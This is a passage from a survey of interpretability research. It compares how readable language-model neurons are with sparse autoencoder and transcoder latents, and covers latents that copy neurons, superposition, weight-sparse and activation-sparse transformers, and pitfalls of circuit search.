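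Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For instance, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states, a less exact prediction than "Sacramento" in the original experiment. The labels are also imprecise. A neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes or responds to words ending in "un".

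One neuron from the "say a capital" group gave stronger evidence, because the researchers tested it on all 50 questions of this type. Changing its activation alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The neuron's description mentions the word "is" in sentences about state capitals, which fits this role. But the explanation still leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons.

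### Neurons on the tests designed for latents

Before the circuit results appeared, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) had run SAEBench's SAE tests on neurons in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They tested the neurons both unchanged and in a thresholded version that keeps the ten strongest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero, much as a TopK autoencoder does. The table gives some of their results for a middle layer of each model. Higher scores are better for probing, and lower scores are better for absorption.

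| Units | Probing, Gemma 2 2B | Probing, Llama 3.1 8B | Absorption, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.846 | 0.879 | 0.087 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.854 | not given | 0.025 |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 | 0.000 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 0.768 | 0.832 | 0.000 |
| Neurons of a random network | 0.798 | 0.837 | 0.007 |

Unchanged neurons performed almost as well on probing as the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and showed almost no absorption. Ye and colleagues also found by manual inspection that conceptual features were almost as easy to find among neurons as among latents. They concluded that SAEs offer very limited benefits over reading neurons directly, which requires no extra training.

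The last row, for a network with random weights, makes these scores much less impressive. The random network's absorption was also close to zero, and its neurons did better on probing than the trained network's thresholded neurons, though it had the advantage of keeping all its neurons. The similarity between neurons and latents may therefore partly reflect tests that barely distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

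Thresholding also discards a lot of information. The ten strongest neurons explained only 16% of the variance in the Gemma layer's output, compared with 70% for the SAE. Ten may be too few, and later work kept between 32 and 128.

Ye and colleagues also compared transcoder latents directly with neurons. They found no similar neuron for most latents, and suspected that transcoders create new features instead of representing what the layer does. A year later, a larger comparison found that the latents that resemble neurons are far more important than would be expected from their number.

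### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Comparing a latent with a neuron requires defining the input direction to which the neuron responds. Neurons in these models are gated. Each computes two weighted sums of its input, *g* and *u*, and has the activation σ(*g*)*u*. Because σ resembles a ReLU, the activation is approximately *gu* when *g* is large and positive. A strongly positive activation therefore requires a large *g* + *u*, and a strongly negative one requires a large *g* − *u*. These correspond to two input directions, which are nearly perpendicular in practice, so the paper counts each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

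They call a transcoder latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions have cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7 with the input and output directions of the same neuron. In effect, such a latent is a copy of the neuron. In most of the transcoders, the copies form a distinct cluster when all the latents are plotted by these two similarities.

Latents that copy neurons are a minority of the dictionary but are active more than ten times as often as other latents. In a Gemma 3 4B transcoder two thirds of the way through the model, they made up 9% of the latents but 64% of the activations. This largely reconciles the results with Ye and colleagues' finding that most latents do not resemble neurons.

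Shabalin and Piotrowski say in summary that over half of activations in late layers are copies, but the share depends on the threshold and the layers measured. With a threshold of 0.6 and a single layer two thirds of the way through, it ranged from 38% to 83%. With a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the second half of each model, it ranged from 14% to 59% and exceeded half in seven of the 13 transcoders. Copies were rare in early layers of Gemma 3 4B.

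They then tested whether the other latents match what the layer does. They compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the layer's. For a given input, the Jacobian lists how much each output would change if each input number changed slightly. In late layers of Gemma 3 4B, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The copies alone also scored about 0.3, while all the remaining latents together scored about 0.05. The remaining latents may help to predict the layer's output, but they contribute little to reproducing how it responds to small changes in its input. The researchers did not test larger changes here, such as deleting a feature, which could give a different result.

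Copies were also more stable between training runs. SAEs trained from different starting points often learn different latents, so Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. In a dictionary of a million latents, only about 22,000 had a close match in the second run, and these stable latents accounted for 14% of activations. A dictionary of 32,000 latents had 9,800 stable ones, so making the dictionary about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number.

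The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units when each sign counts separately, and Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that this is close to the number of stable latents, 22,000. But only 10,500 of the stable latents were copies of neurons. The pattern also changed with the training method. With JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own activation threshold, a dictionary of 262,000 latents had 67,000 stable ones and only 13,000 copies, so at least 54,000 stable latents were something else. Nobody has yet explained these latents, and they are the best reason to doubt that neurons are all that transcoders reliably learn.

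The result of training also depends on the starting point. In the TopK transcoders, many latents that were not copies stayed close to their random initial directions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoders with neuron directions instead, the share of encoders with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Training reached the same loss faster, which is another sign that a good fit doesn't identify the right units.

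### Addition with neurons and with latents

If a latent is a copy of a neuron, deleting either should have much the same effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on a mechanism that Feucht and co-workers had already traced to neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, addition depends on 28 neurons in one layer. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. In a transcoder for that layer, 87 latents write to the same part of the output, and removing their contributions lowered accuracy to 30.6%.

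Of those 87 latents, 63 closely resembled the addition neurons. Removing only these lowered accuracy to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the 24 to be artifacts of training. But removing all 87 did far more damage than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 seem to matter when the 63 are missing. Redundant neurons caused the same difficulty in the deletion studies in vision.

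### Mixed meanings below the peak

None of this shows that each neuron has a single meaning. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether neurons do by showing a language model ten texts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asking it which unit a further text belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder latents when the texts came from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range of activations, as the toy models of superposition led us to expect.

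A transcoder latent that copies a neuron is typically active only about a third as often as that neuron is among the 32 strongest neurons in its layer. This is possibly because the latent keeps only part of the neuron's range, which could make the latent easier to read without giving it a new direction.

Neurons were worst at detecting word pairs such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 pairs and, for each, searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the neuron and the transcoder latent that best detected it. The text that most strongly activated the chosen unit contained the word pair for 75.6% of the latents and almost none of the neurons.

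The neurons scored very well on the usual measure, ranking a text with the word pair above one without it 98.8% of the time on average. But a neuron can pass this test while responding even more strongly to unrelated phrases that the test leaves out, as some of the "social security" neurons in Pythia did. This limitation also weakens another of Shabalin and Piotrowski's results, that single neurons matched or beat single transcoder latents on 113 ordinary detection tasks in all eight models they compared.

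The transcoder's success with word pairs depended on how it was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder passed the strongest-text test for 21.7% of pairs, a plain TopK transcoder for 2.6%, and neurons for 0.6%. The neurons of a newer Gemma 4 model passed it for 20.1%. That model is a mixture of experts, which divides its MLP layers into many groups of neurons and uses only a few groups for each token. It has far more neurons per layer, which may make mixing features less necessary.

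Another example shows how a transcoder can separate meanings that neurons mix. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in a late layer responded, none of them specific to red:

- One responds to "red" but also to "transparent".
- One responds to many colour words and to the word "color".
- One responds to words that look or sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy".

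One of their own transcoders had two further latents whose strongest examples all contained "red". The decoder direction of one latent had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the red-and-transparent neuron alone, and 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons. This is what superposition theory predicts for a feature, although a single example can't show how common such features are. For the same prompt, the graph from a different transcoder for that layer contained only copies of the three neurons. One copy had the same mixture of "red" and "transparent" as the original, so a latent that copies a neuron can be ambiguous in the same way.

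### Training networks to have readable neurons

Another approach is to change the network so that training makes its neurons readable. In 2022, Elhage and co-workers made an early attempt with the softmax linear unit, which multiplies each neuron's value by its share under the softmax function. The values (3, 1, 0) become about (2.5, 0.1, 0), so strong neurons suppress weak ones. Elhage and co-workers recognised the method's main weakness, which is that lower activations can hide a neuron's other meanings without removing them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) also describe this weakness in *Sparse Transformer*.

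In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with sparse connections on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Limiting each neuron to few connections should make the network less likely to spread a concept over several neurons.

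They tested this on 20 simple tasks by searching for the smallest part of the network that could do each one. At the same loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 units and nine connections.

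Some units had exactly one meaning across all the training text, but others did not. Gao and colleagues describe the models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best models. Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights fixed improved its circuits but worsened its predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult.

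A 2026 replication confirmed that sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but it also found a more basic problem. It tried the same search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No ordinary language model does this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 units that was right over 95% of the time. The ordinary task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten. With thousands of units to remove, a search can apparently assemble a behaviour that the full network doesn't have.

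The replication found errors in sensible tasks too. Some units responded to different things in the reduced network than in the full one. In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and the names used to find the circuits always had opposite genders. Many of these circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those cases right. The failed circuits had probably learned to pick the opposite of the second name's gender.

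These results are stronger evidence against the search procedure than against sparse training, and one of Gao and colleagues' own circuits passed a demanding test. The circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. If this explanation is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model, with nothing removed, made this mistake.

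### A sparse model of children's stories

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina limited activations instead of weights. Their five-layer model writes simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight strongest can be active at each token.

A language model described each of 100 random neurons using the texts that activated that neuron most, then used the description to judge which of 20 other texts would activate it. The judgments were right 86.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were right 60.5% of the time for an ordinary model with the same loss and 66.7% for an ordinary model with the same number of neurons, so extra width alone doesn't explain the improvement. However, the model with more readable neurons needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model to reach the same loss.

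Small groups of these neurons reproduced individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. With all but eleven neurons set to zero, the model kept 95% of that probability, and deleting those eleven cut it to about a fifth. Across 15 other prompts, the median number needed was 12, though one prompt needed more than the 50 allowed. Korznikov and colleagues selected and scored each set on the same single prompt, so the nonsense-task problem could affect these circuits too. In a separate check, they set a neuron for hunger to a strongly negative value, which made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

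To observe how mixed neurons form, the researchers also trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the model's sparse layers. Each sparse neuron's activity was reflected mostly in about 20 of the new neurons, and each new neuron mostly reflected about 150 sparse ones. One new neuron responded to a mixture that included body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon". The new neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled averages.

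This demonstration of superposition is more realistic than the toy models because the sparse features came from training on text. But fitting the work of 8,192 neurons into 1,024 makes some mixing almost inevitable, so it doesn't show that ordinary language models get their mixed neurons this way.

Because the sparse layer's neurons were known, the researchers could also check whether dictionary learning recovers them. The average similarity between a neuron's output direction and the closest learned direction was 0.71 for a transcoder and 0.47 for an SAE. This supports using transcoders rather than SAEs to study an MLP layer. However, neither method fully recovered the neurons, even though they were sparse and mostly readable, and each method had exactly as many latents as there were neurons.

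### From small circuits to meanings

A small circuit shows that a few neurons are enough for a task, but it doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning. Arora and colleagues looked at the neurons in one of their verb-agreement circuits, and the best neurons made sense. One responds to plural nouns in several languages. Another is positive for the English word "it" and negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. The automatic descriptions of other highly ranked neurons mention chemical production and the letter G in connection with train stations, which have no obvious link to verbs.

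The narrow task helps explain how mixed neurons can form a small circuit. If a neuron responds to plural subjects and to train stations, it acts as a plural detector in any set of sentences without train stations. Superposition theory predicts that features that seldom occur together will share neurons in this way. To show that a neuron means "plural", researchers would have to find that it does the same job across ordinary text.

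The number of neurons also understates how complicated a circuit is. In the verb-agreement task, Arora and colleagues started from 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 connections between them to reach just over 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and suggest grouping similar ones. They ranked neurons by estimated effect instead of searching for the best-performing combination, and tested them on new sentences. This makes the nonsense-task problem of accidental circuits less likely, but nobody has run the nonsense test on their method.

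The first opacity claim, that individual neurons don't give a readable account of a network, is therefore weaker than it looked in 2023. In the later layers of current models, many neurons are readable when strongly active, and they are some of the most reliable units anyone has found. But the claim still holds for these models as a whole, because their neurons have mixed meanings at lower activations and their early layers encode word pairs that no single neuron represents cleanly. The tiny children's-story model is the closest to a counterexample.

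The effect on the second claim, that no other set of units gives a readable account either, is less obvious. Transcoders had been among the best evidence against this claim. But if the latents that best match a layer's behaviour are copies of neurons, their success is evidence about neurons and no longer counts as the discovery of a different set of units. The remaining evidence against the claim comes from latents that are not copies, such as those for word pairs and for "red". These are often easier to read than neurons, but researchers have much less evidence that the network uses them.
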